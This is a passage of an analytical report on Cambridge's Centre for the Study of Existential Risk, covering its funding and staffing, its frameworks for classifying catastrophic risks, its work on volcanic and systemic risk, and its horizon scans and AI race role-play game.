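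Even an endowed chair may not be permanent. The university set up the cancer chair for its first holder only. The Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2026) proposes the same for a computer science chair that will also be funded from endowment income. It is unclear whether this limit applies to the Rees Feinberg chair. Rees called the gift "a step towards" making CSER permanent, and Amadae hopes it will persuade other donors to give on the same scale.

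The chair seems to be vacant. The university's accounts of the gift, including *Spotlight on cultivation*, name no holder, and ITH's June 2026 profile of Amadae gives her only the title of director. Delay would not be unusual, because Cambridge has to formally approve a new professorship before electors can choose someone, and the electors may fail to agree. In July 2026 the Cambridge University Reporter announced that the electors to a chair in economics had been unable to fill it.

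### Staff numbers

The centre grew quickly after its first appointments and later shrank. The published counts do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Number | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 8 | Researchers |
| May 2021 | About 30 | Staff |
| April 2022 | 28 | People at the centre |
| July 2022 | 25 | Researchers whom the new director would lead |
| January 2025 | 18 | Staff, 10 of them in research posts |

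The safest comparison is the fall from 28 people to 18, a loss of more than a third of CSER's staff in under three years. The second Templeton grant and the five years of funding that began in 2019 both ended in that period. The dates suggest that CSER could not replace all of this money, though some people may have left for other reasons. Of the three people hired under the second Templeton grant, Mani was still on the staff in January 2025, by then as a senior research associate, and Richards and Rios Rojas had become affiliates.

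Many others who left kept a similar connection, including Luke Kemp, Ellen Quigley and Matthijs Maas. In January 2025, CSER listed 26 research affiliates in addition to these former staff, which was more than its number of employees. Listing them on the website makes the centre look larger than its paid staff.

The shortage of administrators in 2016 had eased. The 18 staff included deputy director Jessica Bland, academic project manager Haydn Belfield and five administrators. One of the five managed the whole of ITH and another was her deputy, so they did not spend all their time on CSER. The research staff were five senior research associates, four research associates and a temporary assistant. Only Avin remained of the three researchers who had joined between September 2015 and February 2016.

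By May 2026 Avin had become an assistant research professor. The Institute for Technology and Humanity then listed 27 academic staff across its three centres. At least 13 of them belonged to CFI or CHIA, so at most 14 were at CSER. Mani and SJ Beard, both senior research associates in 2025, are not on the list, but neither is Hammer. They may have left, or ITH may count some of its researchers elsewhere, so the list does not show whether CSER has grown since January 2025.

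## Conceptual work: classifying catastrophic risks by systems and vulnerabilities

A list of global threats usually has one entry for each cause, such as asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. This is a convenient way to divide the work among specialists, but several causes can do the same damage. A large asteroid, a very large eruption and a nuclear war could each put enough dust, sulphur or soot into the air to dim the sun and ruin harvests for years. The list also leaves out small events, such as a severed cable or a failed crop, that would cause a global disaster only in combination.

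Shahar Avin and Bonnie Wintle, two of CSER's first three researchers, classified catastrophes by how the harm would happen. They worked with four colleagues, including Martin Rees and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

### Critical systems, spread and failures of prevention

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a catastrophe by the critical system that breaks, the mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and people's failure to prevent or limit it.

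A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form. The authors sorted these systems into seven groups, arranged in levels that each depend on the ones below. Physical conditions and natural cycles, such as those of water and carbon, are at the bottom. Cells, organs and whole organisms come next, followed by ecosystems and then the systems people have built, such as food supply and health care. People die at once if their organs fail, whereas food supply and health care keep the population at its present size and help it to recover. A long failure of water or electricity supplies could therefore do more harm than the event that caused it.

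A drought that ruins one region's harvest becomes a global catastrophe only if something spreads the damage further. "Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks" describes how harm can spread through natural processes, such as winds that carry dust, and through human networks, such as airlines and the internet. It also describes replicators, which copy themselves or are copied by people. These include viruses, computer worms and ideas, such as instructions for making a pathogen. Mechanisms can also combine. For example, a virus spreads much faster once it reaches an airport.

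Failures of prevention range from one person's misjudgement to political conflicts that stop states from cooperating. The paper's example is the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan. The nuclear industry's regulators were also responsible for promoting it, which gave them a reason to overlook its faults.

The paper outlines how to classify a pandemic that starts with a laboratory accident. The first critical systems affected are those of the human body, though health care and food supply could follow if too many workers fell ill. The pathogen spreads by copying itself, helped by transport networks, air and water. The failures might include a technician who misjudges the danger, a laboratory with too few staff, and international monitoring too weak to detect either problem. Each part of the classification suggests a remedy: a vaccine protects the body, travel limits slow the spread, and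 better staffing makes the accident less likely.

A natural pandemic could damage the same systems and spread in the same way as one that began with a laboratory leak. But if the natural pandemic started because a government had neglected to monitor diseases in animals, stricter laboratory rules would not have prevented it. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to look at the failures that led to each pandemic as well as the damage.

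The authors then drew a grid for eight scenarios, with critical systems on one axis and spread mechanisms on the other. They left out failures of prevention because including them would have meant dividing each scenario into many smaller ones. In the grid, an asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war all dimmed the sun and caused harvests to fail. The authors concluded that ways of producing food without sunlight might deserve more attention. They also suggested using the grid to decide which experts to call in an emergency, and to look for unknown threats among unstudied combinations of system and spread mechanism.

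The pattern in the grid depends partly on the choice of scenarios. Three of the eight would reduce sunlight, so food supply was likely to stand out. If those three had been different kinds of cyberattack, digital networks would have looked like the weak point.

### "Boring apocalypses"

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argued in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that a civilisation with enough weaknesses could collapse without any spectacular hazard. They had presented the paper at CSER's first conference on catastrophic risk in 2016, but the work came from Denmark. Hin-Yan Liu was at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Researchers from University of Copenhagen Describe Findings in Futures*, and the university's research portal lists the paper under its centres for disaster research and climate law. Matthijs Maas later joined CSER. Liu and Kristian Lauta, a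 professor of disaster law, were still in Copenhagen in 2024, according to Open Book Publishers' *Contributors*.

Liu and colleagues applied the formula for ordinary disasters to existential risk, treating it as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. They define a hazard as "what kills us" and a vulnerability as "how we die". Exposure here means the point of contact between a hazard and a vulnerability, whereas in this report's earlier flood example it meant the value of the houses on the street. An earthquake endangers a town only if the buildings are weak and the town stands in an earthquake zone. They put no numbers into the formula, so multiplying the factors means little more than that the risk disappears if any one of them is zero.

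They sorted vulnerabilities and exposures by how people came to have them, borrowing from the lawyer's distinction between omission, negligence and intention.

| Type | Example of a vulnerability | Example of an exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological (part of being human on Earth) | People need a steady supply of food, water and air. | Asteroids can hit the planet they live on. |
| Passive or indirect | No country had deployed an asteroid defence. | Fishing fleets take more fish than the sea can replace. |
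| Active or direct | Power grids are centralised and alike, so a solar flare could disable them. | Farms and cities replace forests. |
| Intentional | A nuclear state plans to launch on a warning that could be false. | States keep nuclear weapons to deter their enemies. |

Some vulnerabilities are cultural. The paper's examples include distrust of the authorities during a disaster and the habit of dismissing extreme risks with "Terminator headlines", which CSER encountered in 2012. Exposure can also be a choice. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States spent billions rebuilding New Orleans on a site that remains unsafe, because people had reasons to live there that mattered more to them than safety.

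Liu and colleagues accepted that a large enough hazard could end humanity by itself, but argued that such a hazard was not necessary. If vulnerabilities are severe, a minor event might start a slow, complex collapse, which they called a "boring apocalypse". Preventing a nuclear war would achieve little if ecosystems or social order failed a few decades later. A remedy for one hazard can also make another worse. AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pathogen, but a dictator could use it against opponents, and it might weaken deterrence by revealing the position of hidden nuclear forces.

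The claim that small shocks can bring down a weakened society is based on studies of past civilisations, none of them global. The paper's categories also overlap. AI appears as a hazard, an intentional vulnerability and an indirect exposure, so two researchers could easily classify the same danger differently. The scheme is more useful for showing where law can help. Governments cannot remove the human need for air, for example, but they can change the rules for launching missiles.

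### Moderate eruptions in crowded places

Lara Mani of CSER and two colleagues applied this approach to volcanoes. Volcanologists measure eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8. At the higher levels, each step means roughly ten times as much erupted material. Research on global disasters had concentrated on levels 7 and 8. Tambora, a level 7 eruption in Indonesia in 1815, put so much sulphur into the upper atmosphere that crops failed across Europe.

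Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, considered eruptions at levels 3 to 6 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index. They looked for regions where volcanoes capable of such eruptions lie close to shipping lanes, submarine cables, air routes or essential factories, and called these regions pinch points. They chose seven by their own judgement of how much the world depends on each.

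| Pinch point | Volcanoes | What an eruption could disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tatun group, on the edge of Taipei | The port and power supply used by TSMC, which makes over 90% of the most advanced chips |
| China and Korea | Mount Paektu | Busy air routes from Seoul to Japan, and shipping in the Sea of Japan |
| Luzon Strait | Pinatubo, Mayon, Taal and others | At least 17 submarine cables and a major shipping route |
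| Strait of Malacca | Sinabung, Toba, Merapi | A route for about 40% of world trade, and crowded airspace |
| Mediterranean | Santorini, Vesuvius, Campi Flegrei | Shipping through the Suez Canal, submarine cables and European airspace |
| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla, Grímsvötn | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Glacier Peak, Baker | Seattle's ports and airports, and airspace as far as Canada |

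The researchers then drew an event tree, a diagram that starts with an eruption and branches into its possible consequences. In the Luzon Strait, for example, an eruption could set off an underwater landslide, which could cut cables and disrupt banks and stock markets in several countries. In 2006, an earthquake off Taiwan caused landslides that severed nine cables and cut communications in Hong Kong by up to 80%. Eleven ships needed 49 days to repair the cables.

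Mani and colleagues compared two eruptions to show that an eruption's location can matter more than its size. Pinatubo, in the Philippines, erupted in 1991 at level 6 and cost about $740 million in 2021 prices. Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, erupted in 2010 at level 4, about a hundredth of the size. Winds carried its ash over Europe, airspace closed, and the world economy lost $5 billion, almost seven times as much.

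The comparison is good evidence about economic cost, but $5 billion was less than a ten-thousandth of the world's output that year. Whether such an event counts as a global catastrophe depends on the definition. Mani and colleagues define one as serious damage to human welfare on a global scale. Other researchers, including Mani in later work, use the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough guide. None of the past events in the paper killed close to that many people.

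The paper's much larger losses come from earlier modelling of level 6 eruptions. If Merapi closed the airspace of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, the world might lose up to $2.51 trillion over five years. For Rainier the figure is $7.63 trillion. The Merapi estimate is about 500 times the actual loss in 2010, so the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Both figures are for eruptions at the top of the range that the authors call moderate. A level 6 eruption is about a thousand times the size of a level 3, and the paper does not show that a level 3 eruption could do comparable harm.

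The 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga, in the Pacific, also supports the point about location. It was the most intense eruption that modern instruments have recorded. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Place to Hide?* that it cut Tonga's own cables but did little damage elsewhere, because it was far from globally important infrastructure. They add that an eruption's effect on the climate depends less on its size than on how much sulphur it releases, its latitude and the season.

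According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (2022), a level 7 eruption would probably cause a global catastrophe through its effects on the climate, and a level 8 might end civilisation. Mani and colleagues wanted governments to assess moderate eruptions as well, partly because more can be done to limit the harm they cause, such as laying a new cable by another route.

### How links between systems spread harm

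In the Luzon Strait the danger comes from a chain of failures, and systems with many connections allow many such chains. The policy researcher David Manheim gives a simple formula for them. Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, considers a system that stops working if any of its *N* parts fails. If part *i* fails with probability *F<sub>i</sub>*, independently of the others, the probability that the system fails is

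1 − (1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *F<sub>N</sub>*)

If the system has 100 parts, each with a 1% chance of failure, it has a 63% chance of failing, even though each one is reliable. If each part has an independent spare that is just as reliable, both fail only once in 10,000 cases, and the system's chance of failure drops to about 1%.

However, spares are often not independent. If nine cables run through one strait, a single landslide can cut all of them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) quotes the complexity researcher Dirk Helbing, whose definition of systemic risk centres on this dependence, in which one failure leads to others in a cascade.

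Manheim hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He lists assumptions that would undermine the hypothesis if they were false. At least one critical system, such as farming or transport, must keep giving up robustness for efficiency. Resources must stay too scarce for society to maintain generous backups, and weak points must remain hard to find. Computer networks are a partial counterexample because engineers designed them to survive faults, but only the kinds they expected.

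*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete CSER account of these ideas, and nine of its twelve authors worked at the centre. It describes the risk in terms of hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. Vulnerability is a property a system has before anything goes wrong. Amplification is the process by which a hazard, after it strikes, causes far more damage than its direct impact. When a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the world lost billions of dollars in trade because so much of it passed through one channel.

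Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change. For example, people might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or other catastrophe then stopped the spraying, the temperature would rise very quickly. This danger would have existed since the spraying began.

Arnscheidt and colleagues think that the world is becoming more vulnerable to the largest shocks, for three main reasons. Countries are more closely connected; for example, air passengers rose from 2 billion in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. The world also relies on fewer kinds of things, including a few staple crops, food companies and exporting countries. And most people now depend for food on fertilisers, machinery and other technology that no individual fully understands. They attribute these trends largely to incentives, because a company that drops an expensive backup keeps the savings,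 while everyone shares the harm from a collapse.

Connections also protect people. The authors borrow an image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all fall. Trade is similar. Jehn and colleagues note that grain from Russia helped to prevent famine in Europe after Tambora. In a worldwide crop failure, there would be no such supplier. Nobody knows how large a shock has to be before connections do more harm than good.

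A cascade can also stop partway. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. People then intervened and restored stability, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that connection alone "does not establish that propagation will occur". A researcher who predicts a cascade also has to show why spare equipment, emergency services and other suppliers would fail to stop it.

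### Protection that works against one danger and not another

Jehn and colleagues, including Mani and Luke Kemp, tested Amadae's argument that one measure can help against several catastrophes. They asked which countries are best placed to survive three kinds of disaster: sudden loss of sunlight, large-scale loss of infrastructure, and pandemics. They narrowed 3,200 search results to 75 documents, and experts added 77 more.

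They found no country that was resilient to everything. Australia came closest, but it depends on imported fuel, medicine and fertiliser. Many strengths turned out to be weaknesses in another kind of disaster:

- An island can close its borders in a pandemic, but help is far away if its power grid fails.
- A large industrial base could make food without sunlight, but it usually depends on digital systems that a cyberattack could disable.
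- Farms that use little fertiliser would cope better if factories stopped, but they produce less food to begin with.

These conflicts weaken the hope that Avin and colleagues' grid could be used to find measures that help everywhere. But some measures had few drawbacks. Jehn and colleagues recommend reducing corruption and inequality, making infrastructure less centralised, preparing national plans for global disasters, and researching foods that could be produced in a crisis.

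Their ranking of countries is less secure than these trade-offs. It counts how often documents described a country as resilient or gave the authors grounds to infer that it was. A small group of researchers has written many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand, so other countries may be just as safe but less studied. Just over half of the documents came from experts who followed no common search method.

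### Objections

None of these classifications gives the probability of a catastrophe, which a government needs to set a budget. Suppose that in the next century a nuclear war has a 1% chance of dimming the sun, a super-eruption 0.1% and an asteroid 0.0001%, and that each would starve the same number of people. A reserve of food that needs no sunlight would help in all three cases, but about 91% of its expected benefit would come from nuclear war. A grid with three marks in the same box would make the asteroid look as important as nuclear war. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that probability, cost and effectiveness still need to be considered.

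Arnscheidt and colleagues reply that precise probabilities cannot be calculated for much of this risk, because nobody can know all the connections in the global system or list every possible outcome. They recommend better ways of collecting expert judgement and governments that can adapt quickly. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust exact figures, but officials who choose one project over another are still making a rough guess about probability, even if they don't write it down.

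Researchers can sometimes estimate the damage without knowing how likely the event is. *Resilience* (2026) describes models that calculate what fraction of a system would fail in a given shock. In an earthquake, for example, that fraction depends on how strong the buildings are. Failures that spread within the system require a different kind of model. Researchers can use either kind to identify which part of a network to strengthen first, even if they don't know when the next shock will come or what will cause it.

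Three researchers at Oxford proposed a classification that fits more easily with probabilities. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask how a danger might get past three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance of extinction is then a product:

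P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(global, if there is a catastrophe) × P(extinction, if it is global)

If each factor is 10%, the result is 0.1%, and halving any one factor halves the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that all three layers should usually receive substantial funding, which is reasonable if the first improvements to each layer are the cheapest. Their scheme covers only extinction, so it gives less guidance on a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to recover. They see it as a complement to the work of Avin and colleagues, whose longer catalogue of 45 critical systems can help find weak points that several dangers share.

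Another complaint is that the systemic approach makes it harder to set priorities. If distrust, fishing, city growth and computer chips all contribute to existential risk, a centre could justify studying almost anything. After Maas published his 2022 talk about CSER, a reader called Nuño commented that some of the centre's work seemed at least a hundred times as valuable as the rest, and asked whether donors could fund only the best parts. Maas replied that he had no well-developed view of the ranking but that donors could support particular lines of work, which leaves them to rank the work themselves.

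Some researchers define the subject more narrowly. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (2025) summarises the view that an existential catastrophe requires one decisive event, several at the same time, or a single chain of events, so many small, independent events do not add up to one. Liu and colleagues could accept most of this, because the small events that worry them are linked. The disagreement is then about evidence. A researcher who wants to include overfishing, for example, should be able to describe the chain that leads from it to a global disaster.

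Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest setting priorities by looking for leverage points, where a small intervention has a large effect. Their example is access to the computing power needed for advanced AI, which governments might regulate more easily than the software. They admit that nobody has yet compared such points across different risks. Until someone does, the approach gives researchers more possible interventions to study but little help in choosing among them.

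Some hazards would overwhelm any amount of resilience. Liu and colleagues concede this for a physics experiment that made the region around Earth uninhabitable. Food stores and spare cables would then be useless, and only prevention would help. The same might be true of an AI far more capable than people, since it could get around any defence people built. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that AI could also contribute to a catastrophe well before it became that capable, for example by destabilising economies or adding to biological and nuclear dangers. Resilience could limit that kind of damage.

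The part of Avin and colleagues' classification that covers failures of prevention applies even to hazards that nobody could survive. For example, a regulator that also promotes the industry it supervises, as in Japan before Fukushima, would be just as dangerous if it oversaw an experiment whose failure would kill everyone.

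## Structured expert judgement and role-play as foresight methods

When nobody can calculate how likely a catastrophe is, researchers can ask well-informed people what they expect and why. CSER's researchers have done this by running two horizon scans of bioengineering, collecting research questions about Britain's biological security, building a role-playing game about AI, and helping to design a way of finding early signs of AI progress.

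In an informal meeting, a senior or talkative expert can settle a question before the others have spoken, and people who disagree may keep quiet. Structured methods limit this by setting rules for who speaks when and who can see whose answers.

The best-known set of rules is the Delphi method. Members of a panel answer the same questions in two or more rounds, without knowing who gave which answer. Between rounds they learn what the group thought and can privately revise their answers. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi. Participants research the candidates, discuss them openly and score them in private. The organisers then combine the scores mathematically, so participants don't have to agree.

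### How a horizon scan works

CSER's two bioengineering scans followed much the same steps:

1. Each participant submits two to five issues, and the organisers merge any duplicates.
2. Everyone privately gives each issue a score of up to 1,000 for its suitability, a mixture of how plausible, new and important it is. They also note whether they had heard of it before.
3. The organisers rank the issues and cut the list roughly in half.
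4. Two or three participants look into each remaining issue. They are usually not the people who proposed it.
5. The panel meets, discusses each issue in turn, and scores it again in private.
6. The organisers rank the issues a second time, and the panel keeps about 20.

The issues have to be similar in breadth. "Regulation of bioengineering" would score well because it covers so much, but it would not help anyone decide what to do.

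People also use scales differently, so the organisers convert each score to a z-score. They subtract the participant's average score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely that participant's scores are spread. The table illustrates this with invented issues and scores. Each cell gives the figure before discussion, then after.

| Invented issue | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average z-score | Rank |
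|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought-proof wheat | 900 → 500 | 520 → 480 | 800 → 400 | 1.04 → −0.75 | 1 → 3 |
| Hacked laboratory robots | 700 → 700 | 540 → 540 | 600 → 600 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 2 → 2 |
| Glowing house plants | 300 → 300 | 500 → 500 | 400 → 200 | −0.75 → −1.04 | 3 → 4 |
| Vaccines grown in lettuce | 500 → 900 | 480 → 520 | 200 → 800 | −1.04 → 1.04 | 4 → 1 |

Ben's scores all lie within 60 points of one another, while Ann's span 600. Ben's preferences would hardly count in a plain average, but converting the scores to z-scores gives him the same weight as Ann.

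Suppose the panel can keep two issues and, before the discussion, would have chosen the wheat and the robots. Then the person who investigated the wheat reports that farmers already grow it, so it is no longer new, and someone else describes an experiment that solved the main problem with lettuce vaccines. The lettuce vaccines move from last place to first, and the wheat drops out. If the experiment later turned out to be flawed, the discussion would have made the ranking worse, and the scores would not show this.

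### The bioengineering scans of 2017 and 2020

The earlier scan, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), used a panel of 27 people from Britain and the United States. Most were scholars or innovators, and none took part as a policymaker. They proposed 70 issues, cut them to 34, and chose the final 20 after a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016.

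One of the 20 was redesigning the genetic code. Natural viruses could not easily infect a microbe with an altered code, which would be useful in a factory, but the microbe might grow unchecked if it escaped. Another was the automated "cloud lab", where robots run experiments from instructions sent over the internet. An attacker might alter a digital DNA sequence so that the lab made something harmful without its operators knowing.

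The panelists did not agree closely. Agreement between their first-round scores was 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Wintle and colleagues call this substantial, and it was far more than chance would produce. But the typical correlation between two participants' rankings was only about 0.11, so one expert's list was a poor predictor of another's. Averaging reduces the effect of some of this disagreement, but a different panel would probably have chosen a somewhat different set of 20 issues.

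The next scan, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), drew on a wider group of 38 people from six continents, about 40% of them from the humanities and social sciences. Half had taken part in the 2017 scan. The group proposed 83 issues, kept 41 for discussion and again finished with 20.

To keep the panel from settling on safe choices, the organisers secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues, and asked two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the nine speculative proposals reached the final list, a much higher rate than for the other proposals. The numbers are small, but they suggest that experts have unusual ideas they would not put forward unless asked.

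Discussion seemed to change the result a great deal. Of the final 20 issues, 11 had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round, including four of the eventual top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation worked. However, a random draw of 20 from the 41 issues would, on average, include about ten from outside the original top 20, so the first scores were almost no guide to which issues would make the final list.

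The discussion may well have supplied facts that people lacked when they first voted. But only 25 of the 38 participants came to the workshop, so a smaller group cast the second votes. The absentees included the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia. Because the scores varied so much from person to person, they would also have shifted somewhat without any discussion. The organisers could have separated these effects by asking a second group to score the issues again without meeting.

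The new list differed a good deal from the old one. It included the growing influence of wealthy donors on biological research, the use of DNA databases by police and governments, and drugs that might make a population more submissive. Kemp and colleagues attribute the differences to new participants, a broader definition of bioengineering and three years of research, but their comparison cannot show how much each mattered.

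A scan is better suited to finding neglected subjects than to deciding which matter most, and neither list ranks the greatest biological dangers. The 2017 panel left out extreme risks from small malicious groups because specialists already discussed them widely. Many of the issues that it and its successor chose, such as plants that clean contaminated soil, are far from existential risks.

The scores also don't show how likely an issue is. An issue might score 700 because it is likely and moderately important, or because it is unlikely but would change the world. Kemp and colleagues considered scoring likelihood, novelty and impact separately, and asking people how uncertain they were, but decided against it, partly because experts are poor at judging their own uncertainty.

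### What the panels caught and missed

Both panels sorted their issues by when they expected them to become relevant. By 2026 several had produced clear results.

| Issue | Scan and expected timing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | 2017, within 5 years | In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited. |
| Enhanced photosynthesis | 2017, within 5 years | A 2018 study reported about 20% more plant growth in the field. |
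| Vaccines made in plants | 2017, in 5 to 10 years | Canada approved a plant-made Covid-19 vaccine in 2022, but the manufacturer's owner decided to close it the next year. |
| Technology that can be adapted quickly to new diseases | 2017, after more than 10 years | Several Covid-19 vaccines that used such technology were in use by the end of 2020. |
| Design of proteins for a chosen function | 2020, within 5 years | The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to work on designing proteins and predicting their structure. |
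| Replacement organs from pigs | 2020, after more than 10 years | In January 2022 American surgeons gave a living patient a heart from a gene-edited pig. |

The panels recognised important subjects but were less reliable about timing. They placed adaptable vaccines and pig organs in the group furthest in the future, but both reached patients within about four years. Wintle and colleagues had warned that "relevance" was a fuzzy measure, since an issue can matter to researchers long before it affects the public.

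These successes are also easier to find than the failures. Genome editing was already in the news in 2017, so naming it required little foresight. In any list of 40 broad topics from a fast-moving science, there will be progress on some. A fair test would set the scoring rules in advance and apply them to all 40. In defence of the method, Kemp and colleagues cite a review of a long-term Delphi study of health care, which found that the panel had been right about 14 of 18 developments. That is encouraging, but the study involved different experts and questions.

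One of the clearest omissions from the 2017 scan was xenobiology, the study of life with unfamiliar chemistry, which the panel set aside under the exercise's rules as too improbable or too far off. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms of this kind built from mirror images of natural molecules. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Wintle and colleagues had acknowledged that remote subjects can make good horizon-scanning issues because they are remote, and had suggested a separate exercise for them.

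Neither panel foresaw the role of chatbots, either. Both expected AI to help scientists design experiments or proteins, but neither list mentions a general-purpose program that could coach someone with no training through laboratory work. AI companies now test new models for this ability before releasing them.

### Eighty questions about biological security

The British government's 2018 biological security strategy called for a strong scientific base but did not specify what research was needed. Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) tried to fill this gap in *80 questions for UK biological security*, using a related method that produces research questions instead of emerging issues.

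Six organisers invited 59 experts, and 41 agreed to take part. They came from 12 universities, five government agencies and five other institutes, with one person from business and one parliamentarian. They consulted 168 colleagues and submitted 450 questions. After an anonymous vote, 35 of the participants met in Cambridge in July 2019 and sorted the questions into gold, silver and bronze groups, with 80 in gold.

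Disease was the largest category, with 18 questions. The others covered governance, invasive species, deliberate misuse, communication and bioengineering. The questions included how Britain could carry out a quarantine and persuade people to comply, how to detect unusual outbreaks sooner, and how to prepare for diseases nobody had yet identified. The first known cases of Covid-19 appeared about five months after the workshop, too soon for anyone to fill the important gaps in knowledge the panel had found. By the time the list came out in January 2021, the country had spent much of a year under restrictions.

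Four of the disease questions mentioned influenza and none mentioned coronaviruses, although SARS and MERS had already caused deadly outbreaks. The panel's membership may have influenced this. It included Derek Smith, co-author of one of the H5N1 bird flu studies, and three of the four influenza questions were about how animal viruses might adapt to people. The list does not show who proposed them. Kemp and colleagues report that the panel had no specialist in antibiotic resistance or laboratory safety, and only one question was about drug-resistant infections.

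The workshop also lacked some of the protections of the IDEA protocol. Participants sought consensus in open discussion and voted only in the last session. The six people who chaired the discussions had also drawn up the invitation list. Kemp and colleagues are confident that a similarly diverse group would reach similar results, but they did not run a second panel to check. The weak agreement between individuals in the 2017 scan is a reason to doubt that it would.

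Participants were told to propose questions that research could answer, with a measurable outcome. Some of their questions don't meet this standard, such as "How do we manage 'information hazards'?" (knowledge that could help someone cause harm). Others are precise enough to guide a project. One asked how successful horizon scans had been at predicting invasive species, so the panel regarded the value of its own kind of method as an open question.

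### Intelligence Rising

Role-play can show how governments and companies might respond to one another, which a panel that scores issues one at a time cannot. Shahar Avin of CSER and two colleagues at Oxford tried a free-form role-play about AI in 2017, and a larger team later turned it into *Intelligence Rising*.

A typical game has 8 to 12 players. Some play the governments of the United States and China, while others run technology companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn represents two years and has several steps:

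- The teams negotiate, then each chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, from offering visas to researchers to blockading Taiwan.
- Each team also decides how to spend its research capacity on AI. It can keep its research or its policy actions secret.
- All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done.
- A facilitator then works out the results, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for money and for soft, hard and cyber power.

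The teams do research to move up a technology tree, a chart of which advances make others possible. One branch is for AI that understands language and the world, and another is for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. New products can cause problems, such as disinformation or unemployment, that lower a global stability score. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

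When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe. If several teams deploy at once, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 64% with two teams and about 51% with three. Under these rules, a race would be dangerous even if every team were fairly careful.

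*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Companies usually raced one another, and players often stole research secrets. Teams tended to divide into an American and a Chinese bloc. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.

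Agreements to slow AI development or pursue it jointly were rare in the games, and players often broke them in secret. Governments generally reacted to problems after they appeared. In around a third of the most recent games, China used force against Taiwan mainly to gain control of its chip factories. This slowed AI development elsewhere but did not stop it.

The facilitator almost always gave teams the choice of delaying deployment, but no team ever delayed because of immediate safety concerns. Many of these players worked in AI or were training to do so, and players who ran companies had often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. Some groups agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had reached the most advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say those games often went better.

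Real executives might behave differently from players. A player who delays on the last turn may never find out how the game ends, and deploying an unsafe system in a game harms nobody. Executives also face lawsuits, staff resignations and, if the danger is great enough, their own deaths, but they have far more money at stake than any player. The games do not show how often a real company would take such a risk, but they do show that people who understand the danger can still talk themselves into it, which makes a promise of future caution less reassuring.

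Some of the other results follow partly from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, which helps explain why governments often fell behind. The behaviour of the teams playing China is also weak evidence about China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these teams took safety at least as seriously as the American government did in the game, but most of the players came from Europe and North America, so their choices show what educated Westerners imagine a Chinese leader would do.

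The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote about it. To limit bias, a fourth author who had not run any games asked each of them to list lessons separately before they compared notes. But they had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so many of the findings depend on memory. They had also discussed the games with one another for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

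The players in the five conference games were all attending events of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI. Other groups that played included university classes, think tanks, AI companies and, according to Maas, government departments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe the game can greatly change players' beliefs, but in 2024 this was only their impression, and a study based on surveys and interviews was still under way.

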